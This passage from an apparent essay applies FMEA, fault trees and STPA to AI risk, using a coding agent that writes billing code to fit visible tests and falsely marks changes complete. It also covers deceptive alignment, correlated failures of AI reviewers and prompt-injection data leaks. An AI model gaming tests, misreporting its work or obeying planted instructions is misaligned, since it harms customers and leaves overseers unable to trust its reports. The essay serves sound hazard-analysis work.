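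An analyst who already knows about the disposition can make it the failure mode. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) do this for a more alarming tendency in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a survey of risk methods from the non-profit SaferAI. In their illustrative FMEA, the part is the system's "alignment mechanism", such as training on human feedback. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", meaning that the model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. Touzet and colleagues rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, because deception is by definition not obvious.

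The FMEA row is a sensible way to record a worry about deceptive alignment, and the paper concludes that the resulting score justifies more work on measuring and reducing the risk. But the row contains no evidence about any particular model, and its worst rating follows from the definition of deceptive alignment. Researchers had also been discussing the problem for years before anyone put it in an FMEA.

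### The fault tree

At the top of the company's fault tree, code that bills customers wrongly goes live. Three things have to happen together.

```
          Code that bills customers wrongly goes live
                              |
                             AND
         _____________________|_____________________
        |                     |                     |
  Agent submits         Tests let the         Reviewer
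  code that does        code through          approves
  not do the job                              the code
```

The tests miss 10% of ordinary defects, and the reviewer misses 20% of those that remain. Multiplying these figures as though they applied to any bad change gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 undetected bad changes a year.

Multiplying is legitimate, but only with the right factors. For any three events,

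$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the chance that the tests let a change through *given that* it is one of this agent's bad ones. Engineers may replace it with the tests' general miss rate only if the two events are independent, so that knowing about the first tells them nothing about the second. Here it tells them everything. The agent wrote these changes to pass the tests, so the factor is 1, and the answer is 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20.

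The third factor is doubtful as well. The reviewer's 80% catch rate comes from ordinary mistakes, and a reviewer who takes passing tests as a sign that the arithmetic is right may not look for code that recognises three made-up customers. If the reviewer catches only half of such changes, 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50 go live.

Allowing for overlap between the two checks would not have corrected the estimate. If the analyst had kept the 10% and made the most pessimistic assumption, that the reviewer misses everything the tests miss, the estimate would have been 100 × 0.1 = 10 a year, half of 20. The 10% is the tests' miss rate for misplaced decimal points, so it doesn't apply to code written to pass the tests, whatever the analyst assumes about the reviewer.

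Safeguards can fail together. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely et al., 2002) describes *common cause failures*, in which two or more components fail at about the same time for one underlying reason. In one example, installers put in several check valves backwards, and nobody noticed because the valves weren't tested afterwards. According to the handbook, leaving out such causes can lead analysts to greatly underestimate the probability of the top event.

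The billing case fits this description only loosely, because the tests are working. Still, the reward for passing tests explains both why the code is bad and why the tests let it through. The analyst can merge the first two boxes into one event, "agent submits code written to pass the tests", which happens 100 times a year. An AND gate then joins this event to the reviewer's mistake, and the tree gives 20 a year. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, would give the same figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this explicit treatment of dependence among the main advantages of such networks for AI. An analyst can enter the right number in either diagram, but has to know it first.

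### Finding the dependence

The handbook's rules for drawing fault trees can partly reveal a dependence. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to state exactly what each fault is and when it occurs. Under this rule, "Agent submits code that does not do the job" is too vague and could be replaced with "Agent submits code that recognises the three test customers", which would show any reader that the tests won't stop the code. They also tell analysts to assume that a component works normally if doing so would pass a fault along. Applied to the tests, this rule gives the correct factor of 1. But both rules help only after someone has thought of code that recognises test customers.

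Adding lower levels to the tree doesn't easily solve this either. Stamatelatos and his co-authors want analysts to go far enough down to find dependencies, but they have seen more trees that go too deep than trees that stop too soon. A single valve can have over a hundred parts, and listing them all makes the valve itself hard to see in the tree. The coding agent has no smaller parts that would be useful to list below its box. The analyst could list only the training that produced it, and a company that bought the agent may know little about that. The analyst also can't build a fault tree by combining the FMEA rows for the agent, the tests and the reviewer. Their handbook calls this bad practice because an FMEA doesn't record how the failures in different rows are related.

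The company could measure the dependence directly. Before looking at the test results, an accountant could calculate by hand the charges that a random sample of the agent's changes should produce. Among the changes that turn out to be wrong, the share that passed the tests is the missing factor. A share near 100%, when the analyst expected 10%, would be hard to overlook. This check requires no theory of the agent's motives, but someone has to doubt the 10% estimate enough to pay for it.

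Measurement becomes more important if the company replaces the human reviewer with AI reviewers. Suppose it uses two, and each misses 20% of the cheating. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of the bad changes, so 4 a year go live. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate. If half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, both miss 10% of the bad changes for that reason. They both miss about another 1% by coincidence, so about 11 bad changes a year go live.

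Even a beta factor of one half may be too low for two copies of the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another, with the results scored by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of one model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. With that much overlap, the company's two reviewers would let through about 19 bad changes a year, compared with 20 for one reviewer. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff itself, because the second agent depends on what the first gives it. But the association between the agents' failures fell significantly when the second agent was a different model, so sharing a model does seem to matter. Using a model from another vendor made no significant further difference.

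Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that if an analyst fits the wrong model of dependence, more data only shrinks the margin of error around a wrong answer. They prefer to measure how often agents succeed together and calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. This avoids relying on an assumption that the data contradict, but the resulting guarantees are weak. For one four-stage pipeline, they could guarantee a reliability of only 25% from ten such measurements and 41% from fourteen.

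### Published analyses of general-purpose AI

Most published attempts to use these methods on general-purpose AI have produced frameworks and worked illustrations, and few have produced findings about a particular model. The most complete FMEA table is in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026). It lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for twelve failure modes, including invented facts, poisoned memory and agents that get out of a test environment. The table has no ratings, so readers can't use it to rank the failure modes, and none of the twelve is a learned habit of satisfying a test instead of doing the task. Pan and colleagues do warn against the billing analyst's mistake of multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are conditionally independent.

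In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from nuclear engineering's fault-tree tradition but doubt that a tree of component failures is enough. Engineers can't split a neural network into pieces with known failure rates, and an AI system may find a route to failure that isn't on the diagram, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers didn't expect, as the billing agent does. They replace the tree with a workbook that takes assessors through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could harm. The assessors trace routes to harm in both directions and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. They record the results and their assumptions in a report card.

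Broad bands imply less false precision than a figure with two decimal places, but they don't correct an analysis that omits a dependence. The billing analyst's figure of 2 and the true figure of 20 differ by a factor of ten, so they would probably fall in different bands. The workbook's prompts might lead an assessor to ask about the agent's objective, which would help more than the bands.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejects both fault trees and FMEA as methods for a harder problem, in which people can no longer audit, reverse or stop in time what AI agents do to a developer's own code and infrastructure. It rejects fault trees because they trace harm to the failure of individual parts. The billing tree is a counterexample, since it contains a learned habit and two checks that work as intended. The paper's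 stronger objection is that the numbers are missing. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no rate to start from. Carlucci and colleagues also consider tests of what models tend to do too immature to fill the gap, and there is no established way to break such an event into steps.

The lack of data is less serious for frequent, modest harms, because a company can count, for example, how often an agent cheats on billing code. Fault trees can therefore still be useful for some learned dispositions, even though nobody has the data to fill one in for the worst ones.

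### Choosing what to fix

These methods are useful for a disposition that somebody has already recognised. FMEA is good at putting a long list in order. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to sort the alarms from an early-stage AI system that checked accounting documents. Over 220 runs, the rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking, so people had to read about one finding in 43. But the rules could only sort what the monitors had picked up. The experimenters had planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors couldn't tell those runs from clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together masked everything else.

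A fault tree adds numbers that the company can use to compare remedies. In the first version of the billing tree, improving the tests so that they miss 5% of defects instead of 10% cuts bad changes from 2 a year to 1. In the corrected version, the same improvement leaves the figure at 20, because the agent will write code to pass the improved tests too, as long as it can see them. Having an accountant recalculate a few real bills for each change would cut the figure from 20 to 2 if the accountant caught 90% of what the reviewer missed. A wrong tree can therefore lead the company to spend money on the wrong safeguard and still have to pay refunds.

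The same correction shows that the company has no backup for the reviewer on these changes. Fault tree analysts look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The first tree has a minimal cut set of three events, so two safeguards seem to stand between bad code and the customer. In the corrected tree, the tests no longer count as a safeguard, which leaves only the reviewer. For these changes, the reviewer is what the Department of Defense calls a single failure point, an item whose failure makes the system fail, with no spare or alternative procedure to compensate.

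Adding more AI models doesn't necessarily remove a single point of failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses fault-tree logic to analyse three models that read official web pages about chemicals and voted on which hazard warnings applied. The calculated failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2% of requests for the vote, 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle model alone, and at most 3.6% for the best model alone. However many models vote, the system fails at least as often as the program that counts the votes. If that program failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The trial covered only nine substances, too few to reliably separate voting from the best model, but the limit set by the vote-counting program follows from the logic and doesn't depend on the trial data.

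*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends testing most thoroughly wherever only one agent can do a critical job. The same advice applies to a human reviewer. The billing company could slip a few dozen changes into the reviewer's queue, each written to recognise the test customers, and count how many the reviewer stops. The company's estimate of 20 to 50 bad changes a year depends entirely on that count.

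## Using STPA: the control structure and unsafe actions

The billing company's fault tree gave the right figure only after somebody knew that the agent writes code to pass the tests. Suppose an analyst who has never heard of reward hacking carries out an STPA of the same company. The analyst knows what the agent does, who checks its work and what the company wants to avoid.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

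In the first step, the analyst asks the stakeholders what they value and turns each answer into a loss. Customers and the company both want correct bills, so wrong charges to customers are still the loss.

The analyst can define the hazard as live billing code that does not meet its requirement, where "requirement" means whatever the code must do for customers to pay what they owe, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Leveson and Thomas warn against defining a hazard as a departure from a specified function, because the specification may be wrong. For example, if the engineering lead left refunds out of the request, the code could meet its written requirement and still overcharge customers. "Required behaviour" has the same wide meaning below.

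A hazard must also be a state the company wants to prevent. A mid-month switch triggers the overcharge, but the company wants customers to be able to switch, so switching is not a hazard.

Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that live billing code must meet its requirement. The analyst can add a second constraint that if live code does not meet its requirement, the company must find out and correct the charges. Neither constraint names a solution, such as better tests or a second reviewer. Leveson and Thomas advise against doing so this early because the analyst may then overlook a better solution.

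### Who controls what

For the second step, the analyst lists who directs whom, by what actions, and what information comes back.

| Controller | Controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering lead | Reviewer | Sets the rules for reviews | Review records |
| Engineering lead | Agent | Assigns changes, sets permissions, stops the agent | Questions and progress reports |
| Reviewer | Agent | Sends a change back with comments | The revised change and the agent's description of it |
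| Reviewer | Codebase | Approves a change for release | The code and its test results |
| Agent | Codebase | Edits code, runs tests, marks a change complete, withdraws a change | The code and its test results |

In a diagram, the lead would be at the top and the codebase at the bottom, with action arrows pointing down and feedback arrows pointing up. An arrow from the lead to the agent means only that the lead can instruct the agent. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure does not assume obedience.

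Marking a change complete informs the reviewer, as feedback would, but the table lists it as an action because it also moves the code into the queue for release. According to Leveson and Thomas, how such borderline cases are classified seldom affects the results much, because an analyst who treats the report of completion as feedback will examine it in the fourth step anyway. Carlucci and colleagues list only two actions for a developer's internal coding agent, writing code and executing shell commands (text instructions to a computer's operating system). In their analysis, a false report of completion would come up as misleading feedback.

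For each of a controller's responsibilities, the analyst works out what the controller needs to know and where that information could come from. The list of feedback already shows a flaw, because the lead is responsible for correct charges but receives only review records and the agent's own reports. Nothing in the last column comes from real bills. The accountant's check of real bills would supply the missing information if the lead saw the results, and the analyst can recommend this change without any theory about the agent.

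### Controller, controlled process or both

The agent appears twice in the table, once as the controller of the codebase and once as a process controlled by the lead and the reviewer. Some analysts choose only one of these roles.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) notes that an AI can be both a controller and part of a controlled process, but studies only the case in which people control a process that contains it. This focuses the analysis on the people, who can still change their instructions or switch the system off. At the billing company, the analysis would include entries such as "the lead does not stop the agent when it is writing code to fit the tests", but it would leave out the agent's own decisions, such as "marks a change complete".

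It also affects how the analyst records a bad disposition. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, an AI has different goals from the ones its designers intended and obeys only when obeying does not interfere with its own goals. They classify the cause as a failure of the controller's *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. The people in charge are mistaken about the AI, but correcting their beliefs would not change its goals. Barrett and colleagues do say that their framework does not try to address alignment, and they put AI systems that act as controllers outside its scope.

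An analyst who treats the agent only as a controller would miss what people do to it. The analyst would examine the agent's edits but not the lead's decisions to keep assigning it hard changes after customers had complained or to give it permission to release code.

Giving the agent both roles is normal practice in STPA. Leveson and Thomas do so with an airliner's automatic systems, which command the brakes and take commands from the pilots, and Carlucci and colleagues do so with their coding agent. The analysis takes longer because it must cover both sets of actions, but the extra work seems worthwhile for an agent that makes 10,000 changes a year. Even this version shows only the finished agent, because the table leaves out the company that trained it.

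### The table of unsafe actions

An *unsafe control action* is one that creates a hazard in a particular context. In the third step, the analyst considers four ways this can happen for each action. The controller can withhold the action when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". That is plausible, since a controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst can still miss an action or a context, even if the categories are complete.

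For the agent, the table might look like this. Each cell describes a context in which the action, or its absence, is unsafe.

| Agent's action | Withheld | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | Live code is overcharging customers and the lead has assigned the correction | The edited rule also affects charges outside the request | The reviewer has already approved the change | The agent stops after changing a charge but before changing the matching refund |
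| Run tests | The agent has changed how the code calculates charges | The tests have access to live customer accounts | The agent has not finished editing | The agent stops before the refund tests have run |
| Mark a change complete | The change would correct code that is overcharging customers | Required behaviour is missing | The tests are still running | Not applicable |
| Withdraw a change | The change is wrong and awaiting release | The change would correct code that is overcharging customers | The faulty change has already gone live | Not applicable |

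Running the tests on live customer accounts could send people invoices for made-up purchases even if the live billing code is correct, so that entry doesn't lead to the hazard from the first step. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The analyst can go back and add one, such as a customer's account containing a charge for something the customer never bought.

Analysts write each unsafe action as a sentence that names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself and the context, followed by a reference to the hazard. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that provides the command to shift a car into Park while the vehicle is moving. In this form, the billing entry becomes "the agent marks a change complete when required behaviour is missing".

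The context has to be an actual state of affairs, not something the controller believes. "The agent marks a change complete when it wrongly believes the code is finished" breaks this rule because it includes one possible cause and leaves out the others. "The agent marks a change complete, resulting in overcharges" gives a result instead of a context, so it doesn't specify when the agent should not have marked the change complete.

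### Leaving the motive open

The rule about actual states is especially useful for an AI agent. Suppose the agent marks three changes complete, but each lacks required behaviour. In the first, it misread the request. In the second, it followed an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a file it read. In the third, it wrote code to fit the visible tests, a habit from its training. The same entry covers all three, and an analyst can write it without having heard of reward hacking.

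*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted form of STPA in a similar way. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The user loses the same privacy whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker misled it, so the analyst can prohibit the disclosure without deciding which is more likely.

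This matters because motives are hard to establish, and a company that had to prove its agent was misaligned before listing the danger might never list it. But the entry isn't evidence of misalignment. An analyst would write the same entry for a perfectly honest agent, because the method covers what could happen in the worst case.

The next job is to turn the unsafe action into a constraint on the agent, which must not mark a change complete when required behaviour is missing. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate such constraints into logical formulas that a computer can check. For an action that is unsafe when given, the formula is

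$$\mathbf{G}(c \rightarrow \lnot a),$$

where $c$ means that the context holds, $a$ means that the controller gives the action, and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". Whenever $c$ is true, $a$ must be false.

Translating an entry can reveal that it is ambiguous. A "not provided" entry could require the controller to give the action at every moment while the context lasts, or at least once before it ends. Only the second reading makes sense for "the agent does not run the tests after changing how the code calculates charges", and Petzold and von Hanxleden supply a separate formula for that reading.

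A formula helps to enforce a constraint only if something can detect the context. Doshi and colleagues propose a program, separate from the agent, that would intercept each request to use a tool. If the calendar software has labelled an appointment private, the program can stop the agent from putting it in an email. But a piece of billing code has no label to show that required behaviour is missing, and the company needs a reviewer largely because software cannot reliably detect this. The constraint is correct whatever the agent's motive, but enforcing it still depends on people or better tests.

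### How the table grows

Four actions and four ways of being unsafe make 16 cells, two of which don't apply in this example. A competent analyst could fill in the other 14 in an afternoon, but would probably write down only the first context that came to mind for each.

*Context tables*, which Thomas proposed, are more thorough. As Petzold and von Hanxleden describe the method, the analyst makes one table for each action, with a column for every condition that could matter and a row for every combination of those conditions' values, and then checks each row against every way the action could be unsafe. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* applies the method to the command that opens a train's doors. The table's five columns record whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, whether something is blocking the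 door, and the door's position. If each condition has two values, this one command needs 32 rows.

The billing agent could also have five yes-or-no conditions:

- Is required behaviour missing?
- Do the visible tests cover it?
- Does the request mention every rule that applies?
- Is the existing code already overcharging customers?
- Has the reviewer approved the change?

The five conditions make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, which gives 16 × 32 = 512 cases. At a minute each, they would take more than eight hours, and a sixth condition would double that. The actions of the lead and the reviewer would add more cases.

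An analyst can merge many cases. If a train is moving, the doors should normally stay shut whether or not it is beside a platform, so one row can cover both cases. Similarly, if required behaviour is missing, the agent should not mark the change complete, whatever the answers to the other four questions, so one row can cover 16 of the 32 combinations for that cell. But merging is safe only after the analyst has worked out which conditions don't matter, and a wrong guess removes cases without leaving any sign of them.

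Software can now do much of the clerical work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) presents a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and way of being unsafe. A language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. Because the program creates the slots, the model can't accidentally skip a combination. But the model also writes the control structure, including the list of actions, and that earlier step has no such check. An action missing from the list gets no slots, and the slots don't cover every combination of conditions.

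### Agents without a short list of actions

The train's door controller has only a few commands, but a coding agent with shell access can delete a folder, install a program, send a file to another computer, or write a new program that does all three. There are too many possible commands for an analyst to give each one its own row.

The usual answer is to group actions. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a broad action, such as a climb manoeuvre, and later dividing it into separate commands for pitch and thrust. For an agent, the analyst can group commands by effect. Doshi and colleagues want every tool labelled with whether it can read, write or execute, how confidential its data is, and how far its output can be trusted. A rule can then cover hundreds of commands, for example by preventing private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world.

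Cases are easy to miss when the groups are too broad, though. If "changes files" covers both the billing code and the visible tests, the analyst may never write "the agent edits the tests when its code is failing them". Carlucci and colleagues put all shell commands into one row, whose main entry is that the agent executes commands beyond the scope of its task. They left the timing cell empty, but a command to release new code may be within the task and be dangerous only because the agent gives it before the reviewer has finished. Their analysis is deliberately abstract, and a company using it on a real system would need to divide that row.

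Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub where planted instructions led an agent to read files in a private project and then publish their contents in a public one. Reading files and publishing changes are both ordinary work for a coding agent. An analyst who sorts commands into six groups has 36 ordered pairs and 216 sequences of three to consider. Computers are better than people at checking this many sequences. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks of private data when there were no rules, and found none once the rules were in place. This result holds for those tools and for sequences up to that length, provided the labels are correct.

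They also recommend building agents for narrow tasks to avoid part of the problem, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. The billing company could remove the agent's shell access and allow only the four actions in its table. The table would then be complete, because the agent could do nothing else. But one of the four actions is editing code, and the agent can write almost any program, which will run with the billing system's permissions once it is live. Restricting the agent's tools therefore limits what its code can do later much less than it limits what the agent can do while working.

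### Comparison with the FMEA and the fault tree

All three methods describe the agent's cheating in nearly the same way, so an analyst would not choose STPA for its wording. The FMEA row and the fault tree box both describe an agent that hands in code that does not do the job, and the STPA entry describes one that marks a change complete when required behaviour is missing.

The FMEA row needed a cause and a detection rating, and the billing analyst got the rating wrong by assuming that any mistakes would be ordinary ones. The third step of STPA requires neither a cause nor a detection rating. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard against it exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed. The tests' 90% catch rate is therefore no reason to drop the entry or treat it as minor.

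The STPA table has no numbers, so it can't help the company decide whether to deal with the cheating or an unreliable website first. An analyst would fill it in the same way for 2 bad changes a year as for 20.

The STPA table contains a danger that the fault tree left out. In the tree, bad code goes live only if the reviewer approves it. But if the agent edits the code after approval, the company can release a version that no reviewer has seen. The tree needs an OR gate with a second branch for this, and the company needs a rule that any edit cancels the approval. Someone drawing the tree might have thought of this case, but STPA requires the analyst to consider actions taken in the wrong order.

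The table does not show that the agent has a habit of writing code to fit the tests, or that it does so mainly on hard changes. The analyst has to look for such explanations in the fourth step, which gives less guidance. Thomas quotes a complaint that finding unsafe actions "works well, but the scenario process feels ad-hoc".

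## Using STPA: why a trained model would act unsafely

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The result is a *loss scenario*, an account of the causes that lead to an unsafe action or a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that starting from the unsafe actions leaves orders of magnitude fewer causes to consider. They think it hopeless to list every possible flaw in a complex system and then see which ones matter. At the billing company, the unsafe action that most needs explaining is "the agent marks a change complete when required behaviour is missing". If STPA is to uncover the agent's habit of writing code to fit the tests, the analyst must find it in this step.

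### Four reasons for an unsafe action

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. The table shows how they apply to the computer that brakes an airliner after landing and to the billing agent.

| Reason | Brake computer | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure | The computer loses power and sends no brake command | The agent's server crashes and, on restarting, marks an unfinished change complete |
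| Unsafe input from another controller | The crew switch the computer off while the aircraft still needs it | The lead tells the agent to mark every open change complete by Friday |
| Inadequate process model | The wheel speed briefly reads zero, so the computer treats the aircraft as stopped | An outdated note leads the agent to treat refunds as another program's job |
| Inadequate control algorithm | The computer takes too long over its calculations and brakes late | The agent writes code to fit the visible tests |

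A controller's process model is its beliefs, and its *control algorithm* is the way it chooses its actions. The agent's habit belongs in the last row because its server is running, nobody told it to cheat, and it needs no false belief about the code, having written the lines that recognise the three test customers.

Leveson and Thomas then name three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate. Someone may have implemented the specified algorithm badly, the specified algorithm may itself be flawed, or it may have become inadequate over time. In all three cases, somebody has specified an algorithm. Engineers wrote down when the brake computer should brake, so an analyst can compare the code with that document, and the document with what a landing requires.

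Nobody wrote down how the billing agent should decide that a change is complete. The training score its developers chose can't replace the missing specification, because it measures results and doesn't specify how the agent should get them. The heading "inadequate control algorithm" therefore fits the agent's habit, but the analyst can't answer any of the questions under it.

### Thomas's four classes of scenario

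John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, has since tried to make this step less dependent on who carries it out. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the scenarios for each unsafe action into four classes. For the billing agent they would be:

- The agent has correct information that required behaviour is missing but marks the change complete anyway.
- The agent's information is inadequate, for example because the request leaves out the refund rule.
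- The agent doesn't mark the change complete, but the release system receives a completion signal from somewhere else.
- The release system receives no completion signal but puts the code live anyway.

The analyst begins with these broad statements, looks for a remedy for each, and adds detail only where there is none. This saves work but could lead to the wrong remedy at the billing company. Because the tests cover only three customers, an analyst could attribute the incorrect bills to inadequate information and recommend more test customers. That would help an honest agent, but this one would write code to fit the new tests too.

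The classes help prevent this mistake because the analyst must also ask why the agent would make such a decision when its information is correct. Thomas suggests looking at the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, interpretation of its inputs and operating mode, and at any other input that could have outweighed the correct one.

His wording suits a trained model better than the handbook's. His diagram includes "flaws in creation" among the causes of bad decisions, which could cover training, and he doesn't insist that anyone specified the decision rule. He also recognises three kinds of responsibility: those that designers fix, those given as instructions, and those that a controller develops and changes for itself. A learned disposition falls somewhere between these kinds. No designer gave the billing agent its habit, but the agent had it before it started work and keeps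 it from one change to the next.

How far the analyst gets with the question depends on what is known about the controller. Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Suppose the touchdown sensors indicate a landing while the lander is still in the air, even though nothing has failed. The sensors then gave the output their specification prescribes for their input. They signal a landing when vibration exceeds a certain level, so something must have shaken the legs that hard during the descent. An engineer who gets this far has a good chance of thinking of the legs unfolding.

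An analyst can't reason backwards like this about the billing agent. "Worked as specified" has no clear meaning for it, and nobody can work out from its weights which circumstances lead it to mark unfinished code complete. Thomas says the answers may have to come from experts on the system, which for the agent means someone who knows how models behave after this kind of training.

Thomas lists 14 applications of his method since 2016, in fields that include nuclear power, space, aviation and cars, and reports that each one revealed scenarios people had overlooked. This is the inventor's own assessment, and the list doesn't include a language model. He concedes that the method takes longer to teach and learn.

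### A published statement as the specification

AI companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and an analyst could use one as the missing specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

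With the Spec in place, the handbook's three flaws make sense again. If a model doesn't follow the Spec, training has implemented it badly. If a model follows it and customers still get wrong bills, the Spec is flawed. If the Spec suited a chatbot but doesn't suit an agent that can release code, it has become inadequate over time.

The billing agent's habit would count as bad implementation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the new version's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. He quotes a criticism of a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval", which nearly describes the billing agent. This is useful in a dispute with a vendor, who might otherwise reply that the agent does exactly what its training rewarded.

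But a description of good behaviour doesn't show how a model actually decides. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In an evaluation of earlier models, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. None of the six models in the published results reached 90%. "Flawed implementation" therefore applies to all of them, so an analyst who records it for the billing agent has learned very little.

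An overall compliance rate can also hide the habit. The billing agent complies on this point in 99% of all its changes but in only 80% of the hard ones. The design requirement is that the company must measure compliance separately for hard changes and not release them without a further check until that rate is acceptable. But an analyst would ask for separate figures only after suspecting that difficulty matters.

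The revised Spec also drops a distinction that would help at this step, between misaligned goals and execution errors. According to Mowshowitz, the old version listed them as separate sources of risk, and the new one combines them as failures originating with the model. He would have kept them separate, and for hazard analysis he is right, because the remedies differ. To limit the harm from errors, OpenAI (2025) recommended measures such as having the model express uncertainty and stay within bounds. Those measures work for a model that is trying to do the task, but an agent that writes code to look finished is unlikely to disclose that the code is unfinished.

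Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is a constitution. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI sets out principles and rules of action. A rule such as "never report unfinished work as finished" gives a tester something definite to check. A description of good character may cover more unforeseen situations, but two analysts could easily disagree about whether a particular shortcut violates it. With either document, the company has to supply the details of how its own refunds work.

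### Treating the agent like a person

Leveson and Thomas don't need a specification to analyse human controllers. They note that training, procedures and past experience can affect people's decisions. If a flight crew leave a faulty brake computer switched on, for example, the analyst may find that the operating procedures had no instruction to switch it off.

The billing agent's decisions also depend on its training. Barrett and colleagues explicitly compare AI to humans, writing that both are "grown" and both rely on very large neural networks that are hard to see into. According to the handbook, engineers can check an automatic controller's algorithm for a particular mistake, such as assuming that an earlier command took effect, but they can't easily rule out the same mistake in a human mind. They can't easily rule it out in a language model either, even though the model is software, which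 is another reason to compare it to a human controller.

The analyst could imagine a contractor whose pay has depended for years on passing tests they could read in advance. Most people would guess that the contractor had learned to write for the tests, especially when the work was hard. An analyst who has never heard of reward hacking could make the same guess about the agent. Of the three ways to fill the gap in the handbook, this one seems the most likely to find a disposition that nobody has reported.

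There are two design requirements. The developer must also score the agent's work on customers it cannot see during training, and the billing company must use tests the agent cannot read to decide whether a change is acceptable. The company may also have to ask the vendor what the training rewarded, and it may not get an answer.

Comparisons with people can also mislead. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Hardly anyone would expect this of a programmer who had practised writing insecure code. Barrett and colleagues also caution that AI may differ from people in speed, in how strongly it optimises and in how far it can scale up deception. Leveson and Thomas strongly recommend having human factors specialists analyse human controllers. The equivalent specialist for a model would study how training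 affects behaviour, a much younger field with fewer settled results.

### The overseer's false belief

An analyst can also examine the people in charge of the agent instead of how the agent makes decisions. The engineering lead gives the agent hard changes, believing that code that passes the tests does what it should. The unsafe action is then the lead's assigning the work, and its cause is the lead's inadequate process model.

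Leveson and Thomas trace false beliefs to feedback that is wrong, that the controller misreads or ignores, that arrives too late, or that the design never included. The billing company has two of these problems. The reviewer sees correctly that the tests passed but misreads what that means, and the lead gets no feedback from real bills. Leveson and Thomas also warn that automation easily confuses people when it behaves one way most of the time and differently in a few special cases. The agent does honest work on 99% of its changes, which gives the lead reason to trust it with the hard ones.

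The design requirement is that the lead receives a measurement that would differ if the agent were writing code to fit the tests. The accountant's check of real bills would meet this requirement if it gave separate results for hard changes. A company that bought its agent can do this without knowing anything about the training, which makes this the most practical of the three requirements.

But the lead's belief may be true. Suppose the lead has seen the accountant's figures and still assigns hard changes to the agent because nobody else has time for them. Customers keep getting wrong bills even though everyone in charge understands the agent. An analysis that includes the agent's habit only as something the lead doesn't know would miss this case.

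### Barrett and colleagues' table of causes

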